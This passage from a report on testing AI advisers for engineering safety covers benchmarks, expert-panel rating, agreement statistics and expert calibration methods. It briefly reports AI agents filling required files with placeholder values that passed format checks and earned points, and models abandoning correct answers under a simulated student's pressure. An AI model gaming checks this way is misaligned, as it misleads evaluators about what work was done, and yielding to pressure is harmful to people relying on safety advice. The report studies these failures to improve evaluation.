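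In another set of questions, the models received four labelled records and had to choose the more severe of two new cases. They averaged 50.9%, about the same as guessing, and GPT-5 scored 67.1%. The records include quantities such as earthquake depth and financial loss, so a low score is weak evidence about structural judgment.

### Results from newer models

Introductory problems no longer challenge the best models. Apostolakis and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which GPT-4 correctly answered 14% of the statics questions from a professional exam. In their October 2026 test, thirteen models each solved between 64.5% and 97.0% of truss problems and found between 90.4% and 100% of the errors planted in otherwise plausible student work.

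The models differed much more when a simulated student insisted that correct work was wrong, citing friends, a professor and the textbook. On problems each model had solved itself, the worst model rejected the correct work in half the cases and the best in 1.6%. The test had no neutral question for comparison, so it is unclear how much of this was due to the pressure. It also omitted the reverse case, in which an engineer insists that a dangerous design is sound, although that case matters more for safety advice.

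Some 2026 systems still had difficulty with larger structures. *Automating Structural Analysis Across Multiple Software Platforms Using Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on writing programs to analyse 20 building frames, with ten attempts at each. On average, 18% of its OpenSees programs were correct, but none of its programs for the commercial packages SAP2000 and ETABS were. In *A Novel Multi-Agent Architecture to Reduce Hallucinations of Large Language Models* (2026), a system that splits the work among several agents scored above 90% on 20 frame problems. A score therefore applies to the whole system, including its instructions and software, and may not hold for the same model used in a chat window.

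Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Buildrix*, tested even newer models, from the Claude 5.5 and GPT-5.6 families, on eight projects that engineers had already completed. The projects concern energy use and building operation rather than structural safety. The agents averaged 78 points out of 100 and the engineers 84. These scores came from clarified requests, which took the engineers a median of 65 minutes to prepare. On seven of the projects, the agents averaged 75 with the clarified request and 27 with the engineer's original one. The score of 27 understates their ability because most of the failures involved reasonable work in a form that the scoring program could not check.

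The opposite mistake is more worrying for safety. In nine runs of a task to collect weather data, agents filled the required files with placeholder values. The files passed the format checks, and each run scored 50 points.

### Right arithmetic, wrong load path

Suppose a test question is to find the force at each support of a 10-metre beam that rests on a wall at one end and on a post at the other. A load of 10 kilonewtons sits 8 metres from the wall, and the beam's own weight is ignored. An adviser earns full marks for answering that the post carries 10 × 8/10 = 8 kilonewtons and the wall carries the other 2.

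Now suppose the question came from an old drawing of a real building, and builders have since moved the post to the middle of the beam to make room for a door. This changes the load path, the route the load takes to the ground. The post now carries 10 × 8/5 = 16 kilonewtons, and the wall has to hold the beam down.

| | Post at the end, as drawn | Post in the middle, as built |
|---|---|---|
| Force on the post | 8 kN | 16 kN |
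| Force from the wall on the beam | 2 kN upwards | 6 kN downwards |
| Largest bending moment | 16 kN·m, stretching the underside | 30 kN·m, stretching the top |

If the beam only rests on the wall, it will tip. Its own weight balances over the post, so it won't prevent this. In a concrete beam designed from the drawing, most of the steel bars are probably near the underside, but the top is now the part that stretches.

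The adviser's arithmetic was faultless and matches the answer key. Marking against the key can't detect the danger, because the question gave the position of the post. When Liu and colleagues' agent invented a support, the error could be caught by comparison with the key because the problem stated where the real supports were. In an actual building, the engineer often has to find out where the supports are. An adviser that suggested checking the post first would get no marks for it, and could lose marks if the format allowed only two numbers.

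Multiple-choice questions about hazards have a similar weakness. *CivilBench* lists the correct hazard among four options, whereas an inspector on site has to identify hazards without a list.

Models can sometimes notice things without being told to look for them. In a heat pump project in *Buildrix*, eleven runs found a cold-weather operating mode that the engineer's method had missed, and they outscored the engineer. When agents received the engineer's workflow, 15 of 18 runs followed it step by step and only matched the engineer's score.

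A tester could build this into a structural test by supplying a photograph of the post at mid-span, asking only for the forces, and recording whether the adviser mentions that the photograph doesn't match the drawing. The test would also need photographs that do match, to count false alarms. Naser and colleagues propose a related test for the next version of their benchmark, using questions that omit essential information, where the safe response is to ask for it or decline to give a definite answer.

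However, testers can only plant hazards they have thought of. For example, a benchmark based on accepted practice before the Minneapolis collapse would probably have omitted the gusset plates.

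## Expert panels as judges of AI answers

Testers can't mark explanations and recommendations against a fixed answer key, so they usually ask people qualified to give such advice to judge them.

Early attempts were informal. In *Large Language Models in Fire Engineering*, Hostetter, Naser and colleagues (2024) asked early versions of ChatGPT and Google's Bard 27 questions. They wrote the questions themselves, knew which chatbot had produced each answer, and compared the answers with the literature and their own expertise instead of scoring them. ChatGPT performed better. Both versions are obsolete, and Ding, Zheng and colleagues (2026) have since built a language model specifically for fire science. The method's more lasting weakness is that readers can't tell whether other fire engineers would have reached the same verdicts.

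### Setting up a panel

A panel study is designed to make the verdict depend less on which expert gives it. The tester first recruits experts who practise in the field and did not help build the AI adviser or write the questions, ideally people whose accuracy has been measured. *AgentAuditor* (2025), which tests an automatic judge of AI agents' behaviour, compared the judge with human experts, none of whom had helped build the benchmark.

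Next, the tester hides who wrote each answer. In *FUSE* (2026), an evaluation of dangerous AI capabilities, three specialists in chemical and biological safety worked from sheets that showed neither the model's name nor the score from an automatic judge. Hiding the model's name does little good if the experts know that every answer came from an AI. The tester should therefore ask practising engineers to answer some of the same questions, and present all the answers in one format and at a similar length. It is also hard to tell whether 66 out of 100 is a poor result without knowing how competent professionals score under the same rules, which the engineers' answers show.

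The experts then need a rubric (a written scale that describes each score) and some practice in using it. In *Clinical practice guidelines for the treatment of squamous cell carcinoma*, two reviewers scored trial documents, discussed the large differences and scored the documents again until they reached a set level of agreement. They began the formal ratings only after reaching that level.

During the formal ratings, each expert should work alone. *AgentAuditor* barred experts from conferring, changing a submitted judgment or consulting a search engine or language model. The tester then measures how closely the experts agree and handles disputes by a rule chosen in advance, so that nobody can choose a rule to get the result they want.

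### The Hong Kong fire-code study

Qiu and colleagues followed many of these steps in their study of the Hong Kong fire code, but they had no human-written answers for comparison. GPT-5 drafted the questions, sometimes from excerpts of the code, and two architects and a fire engineer then checked and corrected them. Two of these experts reviewed each question and kept it only if both considered it valid. The final set had 400 multiple-choice questions and 100 open ones.

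Of the 12 models, Grok-4 scored highest on the multiple-choice questions, with 90% correct, and DeepSeek-7B scored lowest, with 66%. The prompts for these scores named Hong Kong. Grok-4's score fell to 84% when the prompts left out the city, so an engineer who forgets to mention it may get worse advice.

Architects and fire engineers rated five systems' answers to open-ended questions for accuracy and clarity. At least two experts rated each answer, and they could see a reference answer but not the model's name.

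| System | Multiple-choice answers correct | Rated accuracy of open answers | Rated clarity of open answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 86.0% | 65.9 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, thinking mode | 89.3% | 64.1 | 73.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.5% | 61.9 | 69.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.5% | 57.6 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.5% | 57.4 | 67.2 |

Every system scored higher for clarity than for accuracy. This matters in safety advice because readers may mistake a well-written answer for a correct one.

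The scores of about 90% and 66 can't be compared directly because they use different scales. The multiple-choice score is the share of questions answered correctly, and guessing among four options would score about 25%. The rated score is an average of marks after deductions, so 66 doesn't mean that two-thirds of the answers were right. Qiu and colleagues report that most answers had major problems.

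All five systems date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to the best current models. The test conditions may also have lowered the scores. Qiu and colleagues limited each answer to 512 tokens (somewhat under 400 words). This limit can rarely have cut off GPT-4.1 or Gemini's ordinary mode, which used fewer than 300 tokens per question on average, including the prompt. The prompt's wording probably mattered more, because it asked for a concise answer, while the experts had to deduct 40 points from the accuracy score if critical information was missing and 50 from the clarity score if a conclusion lacked clause references or step-by-step reasoning.

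Using GPT-5 to draft the questions is more likely to have made them too complete than to have favoured models with similar training. A question drafted from a passage of the code tends to supply the facts needed to apply that passage, whereas an architect's real enquiry may leave out how many people use the room. There is little sign of favouritism in the scores, since GPT-4.1, from the same developer as GPT-5, came fourth of five.

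### Weighting errors by danger

A score of 66 also depends on what loses points under the rubric. The Hong Kong experts chose the description that fitted the answer, and each description had a fixed accuracy score.

| Description of the answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Correct, complete and in line with the code | 100 |
| Small errors or omissions that do not fundamentally affect compliance | 90 |
| Cites a real clause that is irrelevant | 80 |
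| Omits critical information | 60 |
| Contains invented content | 30 |
| Fundamentally misunderstands the regulation | 0 |

An average score doesn't show how the errors are distributed. An AI adviser that omits something critical in each of ten answers averages 60, and so does one that gives six perfect answers and four that fundamentally misunderstand the code. An architect would need to handle the two very differently, so a panel should report how many answers fell into each category as well as the average.

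The relative size of the penalties is also open to question. One of the study's questions describes a restaurant for about 80 customers whose main exit is a glass door that swings inward. The reference answer says that the door must swing outward because it serves more than 30 people, and that people must be able to open it without a key. Suppose one adviser gets all of this right but invents a clause number, while another forgets to mention the key. The invented clause could lower the first adviser's score to 30, while the omission could lower the second's only to 60, even though a locked exit could kill people and a false clause number might only waste an hour. There is still a case for penalizing invention heavily, since an adviser that makes up clauses may also make up requirements.

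A rubric weighted by danger would score each error by the harm it could cause if someone followed the answer. Making a stair too narrow could trap people, so it should lose more marks than making it wider than necessary, which costs money. The tester could also limit the number of answers that would directly endanger life, and fail any adviser that exceeds the limit, whatever its average score. To catch omissions, experts could list the hazards in each case before they see any answers. In *AI-assisted HAZOP*, Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) asked experts to judge an AI-written hazard analysis of a portable water plant for coverage as well as accuracy.

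### Measuring how far experts agree

With any rubric, two experts may choose different descriptions for the same answer. If an answer about the restaurant door leaves out one detail, one expert might call the omission small and another critical, and their scores would differ by 30 points.

The usual measure of agreement for numerical ratings is the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) defines it as the variance of interest divided by the total variance. Here, the variance of interest comes from real differences in quality between the answers, and the rest comes from differences between experts and random error. An ICC of 1 means perfect agreement, and a value near 0 means that the ratings give almost no information about which answers are better.

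Suppose two experts rate four answers with the Hong Kong scores.

| Answer | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| C | 60 | 90 | 75 |
| D | 60 | 0 | 30 |

The simplest form of the ICC is:

ICC = (B − W) / (B + (k − 1)W)

Here k is the number of experts, W is the average variance between ratings of the same answer, and B is k times the variance of the answers' mean scores. In this example W is 562.5 and B is 1,912.5, so the ICC is 1,350/2,475, or about 0.55.

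The Hong Kong experts had an ICC of about 0.54, almost the same as in this example. Qiu and colleagues call the agreement moderate and consider it sufficient. That may be enough to compare averages over many questions, but it only weakly supports a verdict on any single answer. In the example, one expert thinks answer D omits something critical, and the other thinks it misunderstands the regulation altogether.

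In *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, Koo and Li (2016) ask researchers to state which of the ten forms of the ICC they used. Qiu and colleagues cite this guideline but don't name the form. If 0.54 describes a single expert's rating, the average of two ratings has a reliability of 2 × 0.54/(1 + 0.54), or about 0.70. If 0.54 describes the average of two ratings, a single rating has a reliability of about 0.37. Liljequist and colleagues regard values below 0.5 as clearly poor, because the unwanted variance is then larger than the variance of interest.

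Some disagreement comes from one expert being stricter than the others. On one set of 50 items in *FUSE*, two experts averaged about 62 and 63 out of 100, while the third averaged 51. One version of the ICC measures only consistency, so it ignores a constant difference like this. Another version also requires the scores to match. Consistency is enough to decide which of two advisers is better if the same experts rate both. If an adviser has to reach a pass mark, the scores themselves matter, because a strict panel could fail an adviser that a lenient one would pass.

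Expert ratings are expensive, so testers look for automatic measures that could replace them. Qiu and colleagues tried four standard text metrics, which score an answer by its similarity to a reference answer, and none correlated significantly with rated accuracy. Disagreement between the experts can explain only part of this. With a reliability of 0.54 to 0.70, even a perfect metric would reach a correlation of only about 0.73 to 0.84 (the square root of the reliability), but that is still well above zero. The more basic problem is that similar wording doesn't make an answer correct. An answer that copies the reference but writes "inward" for "outward" will score very well and be dangerous. On the metric designed to capture meaning, the weakest model in the multiple-choice test (DeepSeek-7B) scored slightly higher than the strongest (Grok-4).

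Language models can match a panel's ratings more closely when they have a rubric and a reference answer. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to score written hazard analyses for cars and compared its scores with those of certified engineers on 180 outputs. The rank correlations ranged from 0.81 to 0.95, depending on the criterion. A high correlation doesn't rule out errors in the cases that matter most. In one of the two comparisons in *FUSE*, the automatic judge understated the danger most in the cases that the experts considered most severe.

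### When experts know that an AI wrote the text

The experts in Hong Kong could read on the rating form that the answers came "from various AI". Qiu and colleagues report that some experts became more sceptical once they knew this, and often gave lower scores. The researchers did not measure the size of the effect. Because every answer came from an AI, this disclosure probably lowered the scores more than it changed the ranking.

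A tester could measure the effect by giving the same answers to two groups of experts and telling one group that an AI wrote them and the other that an engineer did. This takes a fairly large panel. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points, the tester needs about 140 independent ratings in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point bias, and about 565 in each group for a 5-point bias. The Hong Kong analysis used 680 ratings in total.

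Lower scores for AI text may be fair. An expert who distrusts the author may check the clauses more carefully and find real errors that a trusting colleague would miss. Planting errors in some of the answers would help to show whether low scores come from care or prejudice, because careful experts would catch more of the planted errors and prejudiced ones would also mark down correct answers.

### The 32 disputed questions

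Qiu and colleagues excluded 32 of the 100 open questions because the experts disagreed so strongly about them. The scores in the table and the ICC of 0.54 describe the other 68, so agreement across all 100 was probably lower.

Leaving out the 32 disputed questions may not have changed the averages much. Claude Opus scored 65.9 on the other 68. Its average over all 100 could range from 45, if every disputed answer deserved zero, to 77, if every one deserved full marks, and would be about 61 if one expert gave 100 and the other 0 each time. Parts of the ranking are less certain. GPT-4.1 would have fallen behind Qwen2.5-7B if it had scored about half a point less on the disputed questions, whereas Claude Opus would have had to score 18 points less.

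Removing the disputed questions has a larger effect on what the test covers. Two experts had already approved each question, and the raters had a reference answer, yet they still disagreed on nearly a third of the open questions. Qiu and colleagues note that even the Buildings Department, which publishes the code, may interpret a provision in different ways. Architects are probably more likely to seek advice on unclear provisions than on clear ones. If so, the study removed many of the questions that resemble those architects ask in practice.

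Another approach is to have a senior expert settle disagreements. In *SAFARI*, two engineers reviewed each case and agreed on about 90% of their annotations, and a senior engineer decided the rest. This keeps every case, but replaces a real disagreement with one person's opinion. The 90% also can't be compared with the ICC, because it includes agreement by chance. Two reviewers who each labelled a random 95% of cases as safe would agree about 90% of the time.

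For safety advice, it would be better to keep the disputed questions and report them separately. The tester could then check whether the adviser warned that the relevant provision was open to interpretation and suggested asking the authority. A confident answer to a question that divides fire engineers is itself a fault, and a panel can't find it if the tester has removed the question.

### Specialists on AI-written hazard analyses

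Experts have also judged AI systems on the more open task of listing what could go wrong. Two common methods for this task are the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). In a HAZOP, a team works through a plant's pipes and vessels and asks what would happen if, for example, the flow stopped or the pressure rose. In STPA, analysts look at how a system is controlled and ask whether each command, such as "apply the brakes", could cause harm by being absent, unwanted, badly timed or too short.

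In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) asked four models of the GPT-4o generation to write complete HAZOP worksheets from the same plant diagram. Every model scored above 86% for similarity to an expert-prepared worksheet, but only 19% to 37% of the scenarios were valid. As in Hong Kong, similarity to an expert's text was a poor measure of correctness.

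Human judges can be too generous as well. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o analyse an aircraft's braking system. Annotators who knew STPA judged 39 of 50 unsafe control actions and 49 of 50 accident scenarios to be both correct and useful. But 22 of the scenarios concerned hazards from other systems, which the prompt had included as examples. One described a communication fault that stopped a satellite from collecting data. The annotators passed all 22, although Raeisdanaei and colleagues had defined scenarios unrelated to the system as incorrect. The researchers defend this by saying that a scenario may relate to a hazard without involving a particular command. If the annotators had rejected the 22, the success rate for scenarios would have been 54% instead of 98%.

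Kaya, Bovell and colleagues were much harsher in *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (2025). They tested ChatGPT and Gemini on STPA and a related method, and concluded that neither analysed the system as a whole. The studies used different prompts and cases, so they don't directly contradict each other, but a 98% success rate needs to be reported with a description of what the experts were willing to accept.

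Models often do better at suggesting hazards than at judging how serious they are. In *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?*, Collier, Gruss and Abrahams showed product-safety professionals output from ChatGPT 3.5, which is now outdated. The professionals preferred its lists of possible failures to its guidance, which they found too generic. Wu and colleagues found a similar gap in nine newer models, including GPT-5.5. The models identified the people at risk almost perfectly, but the best score for explaining how the hazard arose was only 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. They were also poor at assigning the safety level that determines how strict a car's safety requirements must be.

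The safety levels also show why a panel should record whether an error understates or overstates the danger. When Wu and colleagues asked the models to write out their reasoning first, the share of dangerous cases classed as needing no special safety measures rose from 15% to 41% across all nine models. One model's accuracy also rose, from 24% to 53%, the highest in the study, so a tester who looked only at that model's accuracy would have called the change an improvement.

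### Agreement with the profession

A panel compares advice with what experts currently believe, so it can't show directly that the advice is safe. Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025), in *From Checklists to Chatbots*, had Claude Opus 4.1 analyse how operators might make mistakes during an accident at a nuclear plant, and sent the result to two specialists in the analysis method. Many of their objections were about departures from the method, such as omitting required steps or writing "teamwork" instead of "interteam coordination". Others had more to do with safety, such as the objection that the model had treated cooling the reactor and lowering its pressure as separate tasks, although each affects the other. A panel should separate these kinds of objection, because only some of them bear on whether the plant is safe.

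The more serious problem is that the experts may all make the same mistake. Reviewers in Minneapolis repeatedly missed the thin gusset plates, and reviewers at Oroville Dam in California repeatedly missed the weaknesses of a spillway that broke up in 2017. A panel drawn from the same profession might have approved an AI adviser that also missed these flaws, and might even have marked down one that pointed them out.

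Raeisdanaei and colleagues asked a model to match hazards with the losses they could cause, and checked its answers against the standard STPA handbook. In one radiation therapy example, the model linked a bystander's exposure to radiation with physical injury to a bystander. The handbook did not list this link, so they first counted it as an error, but on review they concluded that the model was right. A panel can guard against such mistakes by re-examining the warnings it has rejected, with a new calculation or inspection where possible, before counting them as false alarms.

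Even so, the profession already understands many dangerous errors. Any competent fire engineer can spot the danger in advice to keep an inward-swinging door on a crowded restaurant before anyone follows it. Suppose an adviser makes 100 unsafe errors, 90 of a kind that experts understand and 10 of a kind that nobody in the field yet recognises. A panel that catches 80% of the familiar errors will find 72 of the 100 within weeks. If a second, independent panel does equally well, about 4 of the familiar errors and all 10 of the unrecognised ones will remain.

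## Measuring experts and AI on questions with known answers

Some safety decisions depend on a quantity that nobody can measure in time, such as how many months a leaking dam would last if its owner did nothing. An engineer or an AI adviser has to estimate it. An evaluator can't check that estimate, but can test how well they estimate similar quantities by asking seed questions, which are questions from the same field whose answers the evaluator knows and they don't.

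The best-known method of this kind is the Classical Model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed at Delft University of Technology. It tests whether experts know how uncertain they are and gives more weight to the judgments of those who do.

### Calibration, information and weights

*TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) sets out the formulas. Experts answer each question with three numbers. They should believe the true value has a 5% chance of being below the first, a 50% chance of being below the second and a 95% chance of being below the third, so the first and third form a 90% range.

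The three numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert's probabilities are right, true values will fall into these intervals with probabilities

p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05)

After N seed questions, the analyst works out the share of true values in each interval, s₁ to s₄, and measures how far these shares depart from p:

r = 2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)]

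The calibration score is the probability that an expert whose probabilities were exactly right would depart from p at least this much by chance:

Calibration score = P(χ² ≥ r)

Here χ² is a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom, so the score is the p-value of a standard statistical test. A score near 0 means the expert's stated probabilities are very unlikely to be right.

Calibration alone isn't enough, because an expert can do fairly well by giving enormous ranges. With ten seeds, someone whose ranges always contain the true value, and whose middle number is too high half the time, still scores 0.55. The model therefore also rewards narrow ranges. For each question, the analyst takes an overall range that covers every expert's numbers and the true value, usually with a 10% margin at each end. If the expert's four intervals take up shares w₁ to w₄ of that range, the information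 score is the average over all questions of:

0.05 ln(0.05/w₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45/w₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45/w₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05/w₄)

An expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by the information score, or zero if calibration is below a cut-off. The analyst then takes a weighted average of the experts' probability distributions. The analyst also scores this average on the seed questions, as if it were another expert, and chooses the cut-off that gives the highest score.

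### Two experts and ten seeds

Suppose two bridge engineers answer ten seed questions about percentages, such as the share of a county's steel bridges that have a cracked weld. To keep the arithmetic simple, expert A answers 20, 50 and 80 to every question, and expert B always answers 40, 50 and 60. The true values are 12, 27, 35, 43, 48, 52, 57, 66, 74 and 88, and the overall range is 0 to 100.

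| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| True values in the four intervals | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Departure from p (r) | 0.89 | 15.0 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.002 |
| Information score | 0.23 | 1.15 |
| Calibration × information | 0.19 | 0.002 |
| Share of the weight | 99% | 1% |

B's information score is five times A's, but B gets almost no weight because six of the ten true values fell outside B's ranges. A's 0.83 is the highest calibration score possible with ten seed questions, since ten values can't be split exactly into shares of 5% and 45%.

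Cooke and Goossens acknowledge that no theorem guarantees these weights will beat a plain average. In this example the plain average does slightly better, because its 90% range of about 21.5 to 78.5 is narrower than A's and misses the same two values.

### How well experts do

Most experts score badly on calibration. Hanea and Nane (2021) found in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* that 73% of 322 experts from the Delft database, which covers subjects from nuclear safety to volcanoes, had calibration scores below 0.05.

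Pooling experts' judgments helps. Cooke and Goossens compared a performance-weighted pool, an equal-weight pool and the best single expert on the database's 45 panels. The performance-weighted pool scored highest in 27 panels. In another 15, it gave all the weight to the best expert, so the two were identical. The equal-weight pool scored highest in one panel and the best expert in two.

This comparison favours performance weights because the same seed questions were used to set the weights and to score the result. Cross-validation avoids this by setting the weights on some of the seed questions and scoring the pooled answers on the rest. According to Hemming, Armstrong and colleagues in *Improving expert forecasts in reliability*, a later analysis by Colson and Cooke suggests that performance weights often beat equal weights, but researchers still disagree about this. In Calleo's simulations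 (*Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, 2026), performance weights reduced the error on new questions by 13 to 19% compared with equal weights. Most of that gain disappeared when the analyst also chose the cut-off that performed best on the seed questions.

In 2017, Hemming and colleagues asked experts to estimate how many aircraft of a new type the Australian forces would lose. On 14 seed questions, which had known answers, the average expert's 90% ranges contained the true value only 5 times (36%). Scores were not clearly linked to experience or self-rated expertise. Pooling the same experts with equal weights captured 13 of the 14 true values (93%), with ranges about twice as wide. Weighting the experts by performance narrowed the pooled ranges somewhat, and they still contained all 13 values. After a discussion, eight of the nine experts improved,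 typically capturing two or three more true values each.

Only nine of the 20 participants could be scored, because the other eleven had looked up or already knew the source of at least one seed answer. Some had misread the instructions and followed the links. Searching the web or having seen the source in training can make a test of an AI adviser invalid in the same way.

### Leaking dams and river levees

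Two panels have used the Classical Model on questions close to the subject of this report. One, described in Brown and Aspinall's *Use of expert opinion elicitation to quantify the internal erosion process* (2004), considered internal erosion, in which water seeping through an earth dam carries soil away and can eventually open a channel. Eleven experts answered 11 seed questions and 63 questions of interest. Brown and Aspinall had trouble finding seed questions that covered the subject but whose answers most of the experts wouldn't know. They had the experts answer during a workshop so that nobody could look anything up.

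The experts also rated one another, and these ratings differed from their scores on the seed questions. Some well-regarded specialists scored worse than their colleagues might have expected, while others scored much better. An owner who chose an adviser by reputation could therefore have chosen badly.

The main question was how long a dam with a clay core would last after someone detected serious erosion. The panel's best estimate was less than a day for the fastest 2% of dams and about four months for the slowest 2%. In a separate questionnaire, respondents from the dam industry estimated that 75% of dams would last longer than four months. The difference affects how often someone needs to visit the dam. But the questionnaire can't show whether the panel was right, since its respondents were also guessing how long each dam would have lasted if nobody had intervened.

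*Expert judgments calibration and combination for assessment of river levee failure probability* (Hathout, Vuillet and colleagues, 2019) describes a French study in which six experts estimated the probability that sections of a river levee would fail. The 30 seed questions used to score them described invented levee sections, and the known answer to each was a computed probability that the slope would slide. A good score therefore showed that an expert agreed with the calculation, which may itself be wrong about real levees.

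The experts' 90% ranges contained between 12 and 20 of the 30 computed values. The weighted pool's ranges contained 18, and two individual experts' ranges contained more. One reason may be that Hathout and colleagues averaged the experts' percentiles instead of their distributions. In *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, Cooke (2016) tried a similar rule on 33 later panels, and the result had a calibration score below 0.05 in 18 of them.

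The levee study also appears to contain a statistical error. Its calibration scores, which range from 0.03 to 0.91, match a chi-square distribution with 29 degrees of freedom instead of three. Recalculating the scores from the same counts with three degrees of freedom puts all six experts below 0.001 and raises the top expert's share of the weight from 40% to about 85%.

Hathout and colleagues then used the weights from the sliding questions to combine answers about internal erosion, scour (the river washing soil away) and overtopping. They had no seeds for these three mechanisms because engineers have no agreed way to calculate them. An expert who understands slopes may know much less about erosion, so the seeds were least helpful on these questions, where the panel most needed help.

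### Objections to the seeds

Skill on the seed questions may not carry over to the real question. This objection is the hardest to answer because the real answer is usually unavailable. Cooke and Goossens accept this and recommend removing one seed or one expert at a time to see how much the result changes, and dropping performance weights if no relevant seeds exist. They also note that performance on general-knowledge questions doesn't predict how well experts do in their own field.

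The score is coarse when there are few seeds. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who gave identical 90% ranges for ten seeds. One scored 0.83 and the other 0.39, only because four of the second expert's middle numbers were exactly right and the model counts an exact hit as in the interval below. Hanea and Nane advise against giving much weight to differences between scores above 0.05. They recommend at least 15 seeds, rather than the eight to ten Cooke originally suggested.

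Calleo reports that other critics object that the calibration score is not a proper scoring rule, so experts might gain by stating beliefs other than their real ones. Cooke and Goossens reply that the full weight, including the cut-off, rewards honest answers in the long run, over many questions.

Calleo worries, in an October 2026 paper, that seed questions often depend on one another. Suppose all ten seed questions ask how fast cracks grew on different bridges in the same year, and that year an unexpected diversion sent heavy lorries over all of them. Because of that one event, a well-calibrated expert would underestimate the growth on nearly every bridge, and the model would count each error as a separate mistake.

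In Calleo's simulations, up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts scored below 0.05 when the seeds were strongly related, although only 5% should have. The simplest correction resembles the one for groups of related structures. It divides N in the formula for r by a design effect, δ, which is 1 for independent seeds and grows as they become more closely related. If δ were 2 in the earlier example, the ten seeds would count as five, and expert B's calibration score would rise from 0.002 to about 0.06. The evidence against B's ranges would be much weaker, although the ranges themselves would be no better.

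Calleo applied the correction to three published panels on conflict and the oil economy, and estimated that their 18 to 21 seed questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If every pair has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of seed questions can carry more information than about 15 independent ones.

Even with the correction, an analyst who has only one set of true values can't fully distinguish a surprise that affected all the seeds from a bias in the expert. The corrected scores also didn't produce better pooled estimates in the simulations, because the uncorrected scores mostly penalised experts who deserved it. Dependence doesn't fully account for experts' poor results either. Across 45 published panels, 75% of experts score below 0.05 with the usual formula, and 53% still would if δ were 2 everywhere.

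### Language models that state ranges

Researchers have begun to test language models in similar ways. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) adapted the Delphi method, in which experts make separate estimates, read an anonymous summary of everyone's reasons and then revise their estimates. A single language model played all five experts, such as a malware specialist and a threat analyst. The study repeated this with five models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1.

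The researchers used cybersecurity benchmarks for the questions with known answers. They showed the panel how often other AI agents had succeeded and asked it to predict the success rate of one more, in a single round without discussion. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by about 4.5 to 6 percentage points on average. Their predictions became far less accurate when the researchers hid the agents' names, so the predictions depended heavily on the models' prior information about those agents.

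The ranges were less reliable than the estimates, and contained the true value in 39 to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz asked for "plausibility ranges" and warned against treating them as calibrated confidence intervals.

They also compared the AI panels with human ones on questions that have no known answer, which can show how closely the panels agreed but not which was more accurate. GPT-5.1's estimates of how much AI would help criminals write malware differed from one human panel's by 5 percentage points on average, while two human panels differed from each other by almost 17. The AI and human panels agreed less on sea level. Under strong warming, the AI panels expected melting ice sheets to add about 65 millimetres by 2050, and the human experts expected 120.

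Asking one model to play five characters is a poor substitute for asking five experts. In a study of ransomware, the answers of different characters on the same model initially differed by 2.4 percentage points, and by only 0.5 after they had seen the summary. The answers of the same character on two different models differed by 4.8 points at first and still by 4.4 afterwards. An engineer who wants to use disagreement as a sign of uncertainty would therefore do better to ask different models.

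*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 400 questions about personality, health and jobs. One question was what percentage of Americans had smoked at least 100 cigarettes. The models had to give ranges with a 95% chance of containing the true value, but the ranges contained it only 9 to 44% of the time. Larger models did better. More reasoning effort widened the ranges but did not significantly improve how often they were right.

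| Who answered | Subject | Stated probability | Ranges that held the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine experts (Hemming and colleagues) | Aircraft losses | 90% | 36% |
| Equal-weight pool of the same experts | Aircraft losses | 90% | 93% |
| Six experts (Hathout and colleagues) | Levee sliding | 90% | 40–67% |
| AI panels (Lorenz and Fritz) | Cybersecurity | None given | 39–80% |
| Eleven models (Hobor and colleagues) | Personality, health, jobs | 95% | 9–44% |

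The table doesn't show whether people or models are better calibrated, because some of the questions are much harder than others. Neither AI study gave people the same known-answer questions as the models, and neither included structural or fire questions. Developers have since released stronger models.

Overconfidence can be partly corrected. Hobor and colleagues used 30% of each model's answers to measure how far the true value usually lay from the estimate, relative to the width of the stated range. They then widened the ranges in the remaining answers to match, a technique called conformal prediction. For most models, the widened ranges contained the true value close to 95% of the time.

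Suppose an AI adviser predicts that a crack in a bridge will grow by 10 millimetres, with a range of 8 to 12. If the true values have usually been within two range-widths of its estimates, the corrected range extends 8 millimetres either side of the prediction, from 2 to 18. This range better reflects the adviser's past errors, but it may be too wide to help an engineer decide when to inspect the bridge. The correction also works only if the new questions resemble those used to calculate it.

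### A seed set for a bridge adviser

Suppose a bridge owner wants to know how many months the 40-millimetre crack from the first section would take to break the member. The owner will repair the member before then, so nobody will learn the answer. Seed questions could ask how long other cracks take to grow by a fixed amount, given the photographs, drawings and traffic counts available at the start. Hanea and Nane sort seed questions by whether they come from the same field as the target question and whether their answers lie in the future. The table applies this scheme, from the best kind to the last resort.

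| Seed question: how many months until… | Source of the answer |
|---|---|
| a crack on another steel bridge grows by 10 mm, starting today? | Readings over the coming months |
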